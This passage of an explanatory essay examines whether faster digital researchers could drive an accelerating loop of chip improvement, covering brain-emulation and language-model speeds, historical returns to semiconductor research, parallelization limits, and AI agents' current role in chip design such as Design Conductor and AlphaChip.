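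CerebroSim also saves memory by regenerating its synapses from a formula whenever it needs them. It can do this because the synapses are random within limits set by brain scans. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. An emulation of a particular person would have to store that person's synapses, because they follow no such formula.

Simulations of small networks of neurons can already run faster than real time. Ye's chip simulates 100 milliseconds of a fly's neural activity in about 87 milliseconds, although sustained bright visual input can make it run slightly slower than real time. Ye also lists an earlier model of a patch of cortex, with 77,000 neurons on 35 chips, that ran at 20 times real time. These results support the idea that electronics can outrun neurons, but they don't show that the advantage would hold in a network a million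 times larger, where the distances and the volume of messages are much greater.

### The state of emulation research

The main obstacle to emulating a brain is a lack of data. Researchers need the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity, and models that connect the two. Mapping the wiring has improved most. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map in the 1980s and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced the first complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system.

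Neural activity is harder to capture than wiring. As of the 2025 report, no method had recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. Datasets that combine recordings and wiring from the same animal are especially valuable for fitting a model, but they are very rare. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes a preliminary dataset of this kind for a larval zebrafish.

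In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself, and ate. Its chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation research, responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, is much more modest. The model uses simple neurons and largely leaves out learning and hormones. Engineers chose by hand how signals from the brain should steer the body, and the leg movements came from separate programs trained to imitate walking flies.

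Schons guesses that the first convincing human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but allows for an error of 20 to 50 years. He expects it to be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories. He thinks AI will greatly speed up parts of the work but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of dependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue and can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. If he is even roughly right, the first digital researchers to test the speed-up loop will probably be AIs, not emulations.

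### How fast language models think

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of a word in English. The model calculates one token, adds it to the text, and uses the longer text to calculate the next. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the rate at which the model produces tokens is a fair measure of its serial speed.

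Fetching data often limits how fast a language model produces tokens more than arithmetic does. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. If a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, and the chip can read four trillion bytes per second, each token takes at least 25 milliseconds. The model can then produce at most 40 tokens per second, however quickly the chip can multiply. Ten chips with a tenth of the parameters each could in principle reach 400 tokens per second. In practice they fall short, because the model has dozens of layers that run in order, and the chips have to combine their results within each layer before going on. Many large models read less data by using only some of their parameters for each token.

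*Inference economics of language models* (2025) combines these limits in one model to find the highest serial speed possible at each price per token. Chip design can ease these limits. Cerebras, for example, makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, with memory beside the processors, so data travels a shorter distance.

Tests of Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, show how much a model's speed depends on the hardware and its setup. In May 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second on Cerebras. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*, this was nearly seven times as fast as the next fastest provider and over 65 times as fast as the slowest. Digital Today reports that it was 23 times as fast as the median service, which implies a median of about 43 tokens per second.

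If a person's inner speech runs at 100 words a minute and a token is three-quarters of a word, 981 tokens per second is about 44,000 words a minute, or 440 times human speed. The table uses the same conversion for other services, with some of the rates calculated from reported ratios. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and the Claude models come from *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a post on Cerebras's own site that relies on Artificial Analysis for the competing models.

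| Model and service, 2026 | Tokens per second | Multiple of inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, slowest provider | about 15 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6, median service | about 43 | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 68 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 150 | 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode on Cerebras | up to 750 | 340 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 440 |

These multiples are rough. If inner speech runs at 250 words a minute, the top figure falls from 440 to about 180. People also do a lot of thinking without words, and a model may write several pages to work out something an expert recognizes immediately. The time taken to finish the same task would be a better measure, and it includes other delays. In one test reported by Digital Today, Cerebras took 5.6 seconds to deliver a 500-token answer to a long prompt, though 500 tokens take only half a second at 981 per second. (Kimi's official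 service took 163.7 seconds.) A model doing research would also have to wait for programs and experiments to finish. Still, even the median service produces words about 19 times as fast as the assumed human rate, so only a very large correction would bring the fastest ones down to human speed.

### Fewer fast minds or more slow ones

Within Hanson's cheap range, the money needed to run 1,000 emulations at human speed could instead run one at 1,000 times that speed. The single fast emulation has a slight advantage in memory. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that doubling an emulation's speed doubles the computing it needs, but it still has only one brain's contents to store. A thousand separate emulations would need a thousand times the storage.

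Hanson estimated the slowest speed worth paying for, at which memory costs as much as computing. His middle estimate was a ten-billionth of human speed, which implies that memory costs very little compared with computing at ordinary speeds. That seems plausible for cheap storage, but much less so for the fast memory a running emulation would need for its synapses.

Hanson thinks a single fast mind is most useful for jobs whose parts have to fit together closely, and suggests having one very fast em (a brain emulation) write all of a large, intricate program. Chip design often requires the same close fit. He also expects fast ems to work on urgent projects, at least where thinking takes most of the time. But one fast mind has a narrower set of skills than a team, loses time switching between tasks, and notices delays more when it talks to distant colleagues.

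Faster replies from a language model usually cost more to produce. A chip can read the model's parameters once and use them to produce the next token in many conversations. In the earlier example, those 25 milliseconds of reading could produce one token for a single user or one token for each of a hundred users. But the chip also has to read stored data about each conversation's earlier text, so adding conversations eventually slows them all. A provider who wants the fastest possible replies must run fewer conversations on each chip or spread the model over more chips, which then have to communicate more with each other.

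Engineers can also improve one side of the trade-off without changing the other. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes using ordinary GPUs to process users' prompts and keeping the wafer-sized chips for writing the replies. This arrangement produced five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same output speed. In the speed-up loop, it would let the company run five times as many fast minds on the same electricity, without making any of them think faster.

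### Why clock speed is a poor guide

Many processors run at about three billion clock cycles a second, which is 15 million times the 200 firings a second that Schons uses as a neuron's maximum rate. This ratio doesn't show that digital minds would think 15 million times as fast as people, because a clock cycle is a processor's smallest step and accomplishes very little. For example, a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second and produces 1,000 tokens a second uses a million cycles per token.

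Ye's comparison of fly simulations shows that clock speed can be a misleading guide to simulation speed. The fly chip runs at only 80 MHz, yet its simulation is slightly faster than real time. Earlier software on ordinary processors, whose clocks typically run tens of times faster, took 4.4 to 14 times as long as real time to simulate a smaller fly network. Ye got the extra speed by designing the circuits and memory for the task.

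For a long time, faster clocks made almost every program faster. IBM's PC AT of 1984 ran at 6 million clock cycles per second, and Intel's fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion, over 600 times as many. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6 billion.

Heat stopped the rise. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), the square of the voltage, and the switching rate:

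power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × rate

In the classic pattern, transistors in each new generation of chips were about 0.7 times as wide and long as before, so twice as many fitted into the same area. Capacitance and voltage also fell to 0.7 of their old values, and the clock ran about 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then used about half as much power, so a square centimetre of chip gave off no more heat than before.

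By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage. Transistors that switch at a lower voltage also leak more current when they are off, and this leakage had become a serious waste of power. With the voltage fixed, the same shrinkage and the same rise in clock rate would leave each transistor using as much power as before in half the space, so the heat per square centimetre would double with each generation. Manufacturers instead held clock rates nearly steady and used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip.

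### What parallel chips do for thinking speed

A program that must run its steps one after another gains little from extra processors, but an emulation can use them to update more neurons at the same time. Better chips can therefore still make emulations think faster, even though clock rates have stopped rising. Yudkowsky's equation relied on this link between chips and speed of thought. CerebroSim supports it, since its speed-up was nearly proportional to the number of processors, but the link may weaken once communication between processors limits the speed.

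Data movement has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read data) has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips 1.4-fold. These rates give doubling times of about fifteen months, three years and four years. If connections between chips limit an emulation's speed, Yudkowsky's series should begin with a doubling that takes four years, and it would reach infinity after about eight years instead of four. Buying more chips or writing programs that send fewer messages could make up some of the difference.

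Language models can run only partly in parallel. Many chips can share the work on each token, but the model must still process layers and tokens in order. Feng and colleagues measured a delay of 1.07 millionths of a second for one hop across LineShine's network. If a model had 100 layers and needed two such hops in each, the hops alone would limit it to about 4,700 tokens per second, or roughly 2,100 times the speed of inner speech, no matter how many chips shared the work. Engineers can partly avoid this delay by using a small model to predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks all at once. They can also put more of the model on one chip, as Cerebras does. Either change can make a mind think faster without a higher clock speed, but neither can be repeated indefinitely.

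Developers can also use better hardware for things other than speed. As Er points out, larger and more intelligent models need more computation and data movement, which slows their responses. A laboratory with chips twice as good could run its current model faster, run more copies of it, or train a larger model that thinks better at the old speed. Only running the model faster shortens the time a subjective year takes, as Yudkowsky's series requires.

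## How research effort becomes better chips

In Yudkowsky's series, every doubling of computer speed takes the researchers two subjective years. Under Moore's law, each doubling took about as long as the one before only because companies put more people and money into the research as it got harder. Digital researchers would face the same growing difficulty, so the speed-up loop accelerates only if their speed grows faster than the research gets harder. The historical figures suggest that it would, by a wide margin, provided that faster thinking speeds up all of chip research, a condition that matters more than the growing difficulty.

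### Moore's law needed ever more researchers

The best-known measurement is from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In a working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured output by the growth in transistors per chip, which they treated as a steady 35% a year since 1971 (compounded continuously, so the count doubles every two years). To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided the total by the average pay of American men with degrees to get the number of "effective researchers" the money could have hired. By 2014 that number was 18 times what it was in 1971, but chips were improving no faster. Progress per researcher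 had fallen to about an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of 6.8% a year.

How much research effort has grown depends on which spending one counts, because chip companies also do research that has little to do with Moore's law. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. Bloom and colleagues found that effort rose 8-fold when they used patents to estimate how much of each firm's spending was relevant, and 26-fold when they counted more broadly. Intel's effort rose 347-fold, but the company did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly reflects the growth of one young firm.

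A *Must-Read* from the think tank Equitable Growth objects to the word "harder". It counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which makes chips about 32 million times as dense. If the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as the first one did, each researcher now adds over a million times as much density as before. The objection to the wording is fair, and both descriptions fit the same history. But doublings are the right unit for the speed-up loop, because each doubling of computer speed gives digital researchers twice as much time to think, whether it is the first or the twenty-fifth.

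### Five doublings for one

At one doubling every two years, the 43 years from 1971 to 2014 contain about 21.5 doublings of density. An 18-fold rise in effort is 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density, and this ratio is the returns to research. Dividing the growth rates gives the same answer:

35% ÷ 6.8% ≈ 5.1

Strictly, the returns depend on cumulative effort, but this makes little difference here. When effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, cumulative effort grows at the same rate.

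Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured output as computing per dollar instead of transistor density, which is not the same as computing power. He calculated cumulative research from Bloom and colleagues' spending data, adjusted for inflation. From 1970 to 2008, computing per dollar grew by 61% a year and cumulative research by 8.5%, and the ratio of these rates gives returns of about 7. From 2008 to 2018, the rates were 23% and 5.4%, giving returns of 4.3. Computing per dollar for GPUs grew a little faster, at 28% a year from 2006 to 2022, giving returns of 5.2, which Davidson took as his best guess for the present.

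This estimate lies behind a figure that often appears in discussions of the loop. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), doubling all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings of computing per dollar. (Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

Returns to chip research look high however one measures effort. The last column of this table divides 35% by each of Bloom and colleagues' growth rates.

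| Research spending counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Doublings of density per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count, weighted by patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad count | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Few other fields gain as much from additional research as chips do. By the same method, doubling research effort yields only about 0.3 doublings of productivity in the whole American economy, and about 0.2 or fewer doublings of corn yields. Bloom and colleagues conclude that research productivity fell so quickly in semiconductors because the industry expanded its research so fast. Among the fields they could compare over the long run where research was getting harder, chips showed the mildest diminishing returns.

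### Why the threshold is one

Moravec found that growth is merely exponential when computer speed is proportional to knowledge. The same is true with returns of one, because each doubling of research requires twice as much thought from researchers who think twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same time. With returns of five, doubling all the research done so far makes computers 32 times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much thought, but researchers think 32 times as fast, so it takes a sixteenth as long. With returns of one half, researchers become only 1.4 times as fast with each doubling, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

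With returns of five, each doubling of speed takes about 15% more thought than the last. The intervals in Yudkowsky's series would then be 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, for a total of 4.7 years instead of 4. The growing difficulty that Bloom and colleagues documented therefore delays the end of the series by only about eight months.

A halt in the growth of the number of researchers would make far more difference to people, who would then need about forty years for ten doublings instead of twenty.

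### Thinking is only part of the effort

The 4.7-year figure is based on the assumption that everything in the research budget speeds up along with the researchers, but faster computers would speed up only the researchers' thinking. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which covers equipment and materials as well as salaries, and the industry bought more laboratory equipment as it hired more researchers.

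In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume that human thought makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, so they reduce the returns from five to three. Under this assumption, doubling thought alone, with the same laboratories, would multiply effective research by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, instead of 2. Digital researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast would then do about 63 times as much effective research.

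This may be much too generous at high speeds, because it lets thought substitute for equipment without limit. More thinking can replace some equipment, for example by helping researchers choose better experiments. But if 40% of the time in every project went on steps that thought could not shorten, even infinitely fast researchers would make progress only 2.5 times as fast. Benjamin Jones (2025) models this kind of limit in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and which bottlenecks remain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that such bottlenecks can weaken a feedback loop that is strong at first, so that growth stops accelerating after a while.

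Davidson and colleagues then double their estimate of the returns from three to six, because better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI. They lower it to about four because the easy improvements run out, and lower it again to account for experts who think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. They still consider the returns "comfortably above 1", and put the probability that automated chip research would accelerate by itself at very roughly 65%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

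The upward adjustment doesn't apply to a pure speed-up loop, where researchers become faster but no more capable. Without it, the same reduction for lost easy improvements would lower the returns from three to about two. That is still above the threshold, but by a much smaller margin than the original five.

All these figures also measure density or computing per dollar, which can improve faster than the speed of a mind. The bandwidth of connections between chips has grown by only about 17% a year. Dividing that by Davidson's 5.4% for research effort gives returns of about three for all inputs, and a little under two for thought alone.

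The following table shows how these corrections change the earlier example of ten doublings of speed. No row includes a minimum generation time. Where only thought speeds up, each doubling of speed multiplies effective research by about 1.5.

| Assumption | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's series, where every doubling takes the same amount of thought | just under 4 years |
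| Returns of five, and all research speeds up | 4.7 years |
| Returns of five, but only thought speeds up | 7.7 years |
| Connections between chips limit speed, and only thought speeds up | 19.5 years |
| Returns of one, and all research speeds up | 20 years |

Difficulty alone hardly changes the forecast. Leaving the equipment unchanged adds three years, and measuring speed by the slowest-improving part of the computer adds nearly twelve more. Progress in the fourth row still accelerates, with the first doubling taking four years and the tenth about eight and a half months, but the transition is not sudden. At the old rate, ten doublings of connection bandwidth would take forty years. Builders could speed this up by buying more equipment as computing improved. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of reinvestment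 in a model of several connected research fields.

### Does history overstate the returns?

Dividing one growth rate by another is a crude way to estimate returns. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, finds that doing so probably overstates returns substantially for computer chess programs, the field with the best data in the survey. A better estimate for chess was 0.825, which is below the threshold. Estimates for other kinds of software were very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision. The figure of five for chips comes from the same kind of division, though the survey's estimates above are for software.

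The ratio will be too high if some of the improvement in chips would have happened without the industry's own research. Bloom and colleagues considered whether discoveries elsewhere, such as in another branch of materials science, had helped chip makers. Such help could not explain their main finding, that chip researchers' productivity fell, because it would make those researchers look more productive. It is a problem for the speed-up loop, however, because the estimate then includes progress that chip researchers did not produce. If two-thirds of the progress came from elsewhere, the returns to all chip research would be about 1.7 instead of 5.1, and the returns to thought alone would be about 1.

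The returns are high enough that no single plausible correction would bring the loop down to the threshold, although two or three together might. Digital researchers could presumably also work in the neighbouring fields, which would restore some of the lost returns, but the loop would then have to speed up several sciences at once.

Returns also change over time. Davidson estimates that they fell from about 7 before 2008 to 4.3 in the following decade. In his model, they decline towards zero as computers approach physical limits, so even a strong feedback loop eventually stops accelerating. It therefore matters how much room for improvement remains before those limits.

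Past effort also rose slowly, doubling about once every ten years. In the 4.7-year row of the table, it rises about 1,000-fold in less than five years. Nobody has seen chip research grow nearly this fast. Bloom and colleagues expected duplicated work and a shortage of talent to cause more trouble if an industry tried to double its research in one year. Running the same researchers faster would avoid many of these problems, because they come from adding people.

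### Ten times as many or ten times as fast

Economists often describe research with an equation that separates the growing difficulty of the work from the problems of working in parallel:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, such as computer speed, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly further percentage improvements become harder. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at about 0.2 for chips, assuming that λ is 1.

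The exponent λ sets the penalty for working in parallel, which economists call "stepping on toes". Some researchers duplicate work, and others have to wait for results they need. If λ is 1, there is no penalty, and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is ¾, which Bloom and colleagues tried as a check on their results, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.7 times as fast, and ten times as many only 5.6 times as fast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* explains that the returns to research depend on both exponents. In the equation, the returns are λ/β, which is five for chips when λ is 1.

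Cunningham and colleagues use the same equation to test whether growth will accelerate without outside help. It will if making the technology 1% better raises its absolute rate of improvement by more than 1%. With a fixed number of human researchers and β = 0.2, the increase is 0.8%, so percentage growth gradually slows. If the number of digital researchers rises in proportion to computing, the increase is (0.8 + λ)%, so percentage growth accelerates when λ exceeds 0.2.

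Many models treat extra computing as more workers. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, divides the computing available for each task by the amount one worker needs, and calls the result the number of "digital workers". Such a model does not distinguish between ten workers and one worker who thinks ten times as fast.

For research, that difference can be large. If everything in a laboratory ran ten times as fast, progress would be ten times as fast too. The researchers would duplicate no more work than before, and each result would still arrive in time for the next step. Having ten times as many researchers would make progress only 5.6 times as fast when λ is ¾, because speed multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation, while the number of researchers is raised to the power λ.

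History may understate the benefits of speed, because the chip industry could not make its researchers think faster and had to hire more of them. Its record therefore already includes the parallel penalty. If λ is ¾, the same data imply that β is about 0.15. Doubling cumulative effort with a growing workforce still gives 5.1 doublings of density, but doubling the subjective time that a fixed workforce has spent on research would give 6.9.

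Faster thinking loses its advantage over a larger team once researchers spend most of their time waiting. Suppose a project takes a year, with ten months of thought and two months of waiting for measurements. Half the thinking can be divided among colleagues, and the rest has to be done in order. A team ten times as large finishes in seven and a half months, while the original team thinking ten times as fast finishes in three. At 100 times human speed, the project takes 2.1 months, and further speed can save only three more days. Extra researchers would then be more useful, because they could prepare several designs to test during the same two months.

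### How far research can be divided

The equation places no limit on how fast a large enough group can work. With λ = ¾, it implies that about five million times as many researchers could make two years of progress in chips in ten minutes. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organization Epoch AI, thinks the standard models are wrong about this. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's output in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

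Trammell's solution is to add a ceiling set by what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let people divide research, work on the parts at the same time, and combine the results. An accurate simulation of the robot factory would be one example, because engineers could test many changes on it at once. Effective research then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer. If so, the history of Moore's law contains little evidence about the ceiling, because the industry seldom reached it.

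In his model, the outcome after automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard result holds, and a loop with high enough returns runs away. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology the researchers are improving, growth still runs away, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. High returns in the past are therefore necessary for a runaway loop but no longer sufficient.

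Trammell gives two reasons for expecting a ceiling in AI research. Some steps in an experiment must follow others, so a laboratory with more computers can run more experiments at once but can't finish any of them sooner. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. AI researchers might do this much better than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know and share code and records directly. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, perhaps in a single jump, but not to remove it. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

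Trammell's argument is a bigger problem for Solomonoff's version of the loop, which adds researchers, than for Yudkowsky's, which makes them faster. Trammell names faster-running chips as one of the few things that can shorten a chain of computations. When an experiment runs on a computer, a faster computer shortens both the experiment and the thinking around it. But chip researchers also have to make and measure physical samples, and faster chips don't shorten those steps.

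Nobody has measured this ceiling. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same fixed period to work on it. The problem might be making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and how much better coordination tools raise that number. Fixing the period would help separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem, which the historical data mix together.

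A similar experiment could measure how much faster thinking helps. Providers already offer Kimi K2.6 at very different speeds, so researchers could keep the number of agents fixed and change only how fast they think. The agents would still have to wait for each training run to finish, so the point at which extra speed stopped helping would show how much of the work was thinking.

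## AI in chip research today

AI agents can now turn a page of instructions into a complete design for a simple processor within days, and Google has used AI-designed circuits and layouts in its own chips. But people still set most of the goals and approve the results. Nearly all the public evidence is about chip design rather than the manufacturing methods that fit more transistors onto a chip.

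A new chip begins with its architecture, the plan of what its main parts do and how they exchange data. In logic design, engineers turn this plan into code that describes the circuits. They then test whether the circuits work as intended (verification) and give every component and wire a place on the silicon (physical layout). Sending the finished design to a fab is called tape-out. Other teams, often at other companies, develop the manufacturing process and equipment.

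### Processors designed by agents

In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe a system from their company, Verkor, that handles every stage of chip design from architecture to layout. They gave a group of AI agents 219 words of requirements, a program that simulates how the processor should behave, and free layout software. The agents finished a layout in twelve hours. The processor would run at 1.48 billion clock cycles a second, below the 1.6 billion requested, and perform about as well as a low-end Intel chip from 2011, although it is designed for much newer manufacturing technology. The agents used an academic design kit, and Verkor does not report having manufactured the chip.

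This first version needed very exact instructions. Without a numerical limit on clock cycles per instruction, it sometimes produced a much slower processor. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described a version that could write its own specification. Given a published algorithm for compressing a language model's working memory, some existing software and about a page of instructions, it designed an accelerator in 80 hours. An accelerator is a chip specialised for one kind of calculation, and this one had 5,129 arithmetic units. The agents laid it out for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, which lets engineers test a design without making a new chip. Designs usually run more slowly on an FPGA than on a chip of their own.

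Other groups have used FPGAs in the same way. In August 2026, the start-up Architect Labs announced that its AI had designed an accelerator called Redwood, which it claimed outperforms Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots and similar machines. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that improved a very simple processor. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025) reports two simple processors that each took only about a million tokens to develop, with engineers helping to find faults.

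| System | What people supplied | What the AI produced | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor, March 2026 | 219 words of requirements | A small processor in 12 hours | Simulation |
| Design Conductor 2.0, May 2026 | An algorithm, software and a page of instructions | An AI accelerator in 80 hours | Simulation, with a layout for an FPGA |
| Redwood, August 2026 | A specification by two architects | An AI accelerator in under two weeks | FPGA |
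| RISC-V processor, October 2026 | Goals, design ideas and approval at each stage | Three improvements to a simple processor | FPGA |

Architecture is the stage where people still contribute most. In the October work, a person suggested the major changes, such as having the processor start several instructions at once, and the agents worked out the details. In March, Krishna and colleagues expected experienced architects to remain critical. By May, their agents could make some architectural choices themselves. For example, the agents designed an encryption circuit one way for an FPGA and quite differently for a dedicated chip, to suit each technology.

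A start-up claims that its AI agents designed a new kind of processor, called Frostbite. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple processor that executes instructions strictly in order, and 3.83 times as much on the 15 test programs that AI had not tuned for it. These gains are large, but they come from tests before manufacture, against a simple competitor. Greater efficiency also need not make a digital researcher think faster.

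### Checking the design

Software companies can fix a mistake after release with an update, but a mistake in a chip may mean making the chip again. Krishna and colleagues estimate that the masks alone (the stencils that carry the pattern onto the silicon) cost over $30 million for the most advanced process. Companies therefore often spend more than half of a chip's design budget on verification.

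Agents already do much of this work. While building the first Verkor processor, they compared the values it stored with those from the reference simulator. One mismatch led them to a fault in how the processor handled jumps in a program. It carried out the instructions it had already fetched from after the jump instead of discarding them. The later version of the system generated 918,000 test cases for a single tiny circuit that adds and subtracts. The job took about nine hours, mostly because of the testing.

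This method needs a trustworthy reference to compare the design with. A correct program already exists for a standard processor or a published encryption method, but for a truly new architecture, somebody has to define correct behaviour in writing first. Krishna and colleagues expect design teams to do more of this work at the start of a project, so that the agents have a test to pass.

Running the tests also takes time. Verkor had too few servers to simulate its accelerator on long texts, so the agents tested it with a complete language model on only 64 tokens at a time, while a larger test might use 32,000. In the speed-up loop, faster computers would speed up these simulations as well as the researchers, though perhaps the simulations would speed up less if each new chip were also larger and needed more testing.

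Faster agents wouldn't speed up human review, which Krishna and colleagues call "the major bottleneck" in their own work. Suppose reviewers need four weeks to approve a design that took agents 80 hours. If the agents became ten times as fast, the job would finish only three days sooner. The only remedy Verkor has found is to have its engineers think through the main constraints before the agents start.

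### AlphaChip and the dispute over its layouts

AlphaChip, a Google system for physical layout, has the longest record of AI use in manufactured chips. Given the components in one section of a chip and the connections between them, it places the large components on a grid one at a time. It then receives a score based on wire length and crowding, and over many attempts it learns which placements score well. Google first trains it on sections of earlier chips. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that it then takes hours to produce layouts that would take people weeks or months.

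Google has manufactured chips that use many of AlphaChip's layouts. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 in one version of Google's AI chip, the TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. In the first of these chips, the wires in AlphaChip's ten sections were 3.2% shorter than in layouts by human experts, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*. Shorter wires generally save power and let signals arrive sooner, but a 3.2% reduction is small compared with a doubling of speed. Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* reports that people still did most of the layout work.

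Researchers disagree about whether AlphaChip does better than older software. The journal *Nature* published the method in 2021 and two years later added a warning that it was investigating concerns about the paper. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports that the journal also withdrew an accompanying commentary by Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher who had reviewed the paper but later changed his mind about it. In 2024 *Nature* finished its investigation in Google's favour, removed the warning and published an addendum.

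Kahng and his colleagues had meanwhile tested the method themselves and got poor results. Goldie and colleagues replied that the test was unfair because the testers had skipped the training on earlier chips, used about a twentieth as many processes to collect practice data, stopped too soon, and chosen designs for outdated manufacturing technology. They pointed out that on one processor, the untrained system needed 48 hours to approach what the trained one could do in six.

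Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to meet these objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They used the trained system that Google had released, doubled the recommended length of training, and added designs for newer manufacturing processes. They compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting bad ones. Annealing gave shorter wires in seven of nine cases, but AlphaChip had less total signal delay beyond the permitted limit in six of nine. On the larger designs, human layouts were better in five of six cases.

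AlphaChip also used far more computing. For one design, Cheng and colleagues estimated that it used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with 900 for annealing and under three for a commercial program. The human experts finished each of their layouts in under twelve hours, so it is hard to know how much time AlphaChip would save outside Google.

The two sides tested different things, so their results could both be right. Google trained AlphaChip on sections of TPUs, and it may lay out other TPUs better than it lays out unfamiliar processors. Google has not released those TPU designs, and the licences for commercial layout programs forbid public comparisons. But Goldie and colleagues report a blind internal test from 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one unnamed commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties. Communications of the ACM quotes the academic Patrick Madden, who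 is still puzzled that Google doesn't run the public tests itself.

Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that AI can do this work well enough for expensive commercial chips, but weaker evidence that the chips are better than the best conventional software would have made them.

### AlphaEvolve and better use of existing chips

AlphaEvolve, another Google system, uses language models to propose changes to code. Automatic tests score each change, and the models build on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes one change that removed unnecessary bits from a circuit TPUs use to multiply matrices. TPU designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. It also quotes Jeff Dean,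 the company's chief scientist, as saying that one circuit was so counterintuitive and efficient that the company built it into its next generation of chips. Neither announcement gives a figure for how much faster or more efficient the chips became.

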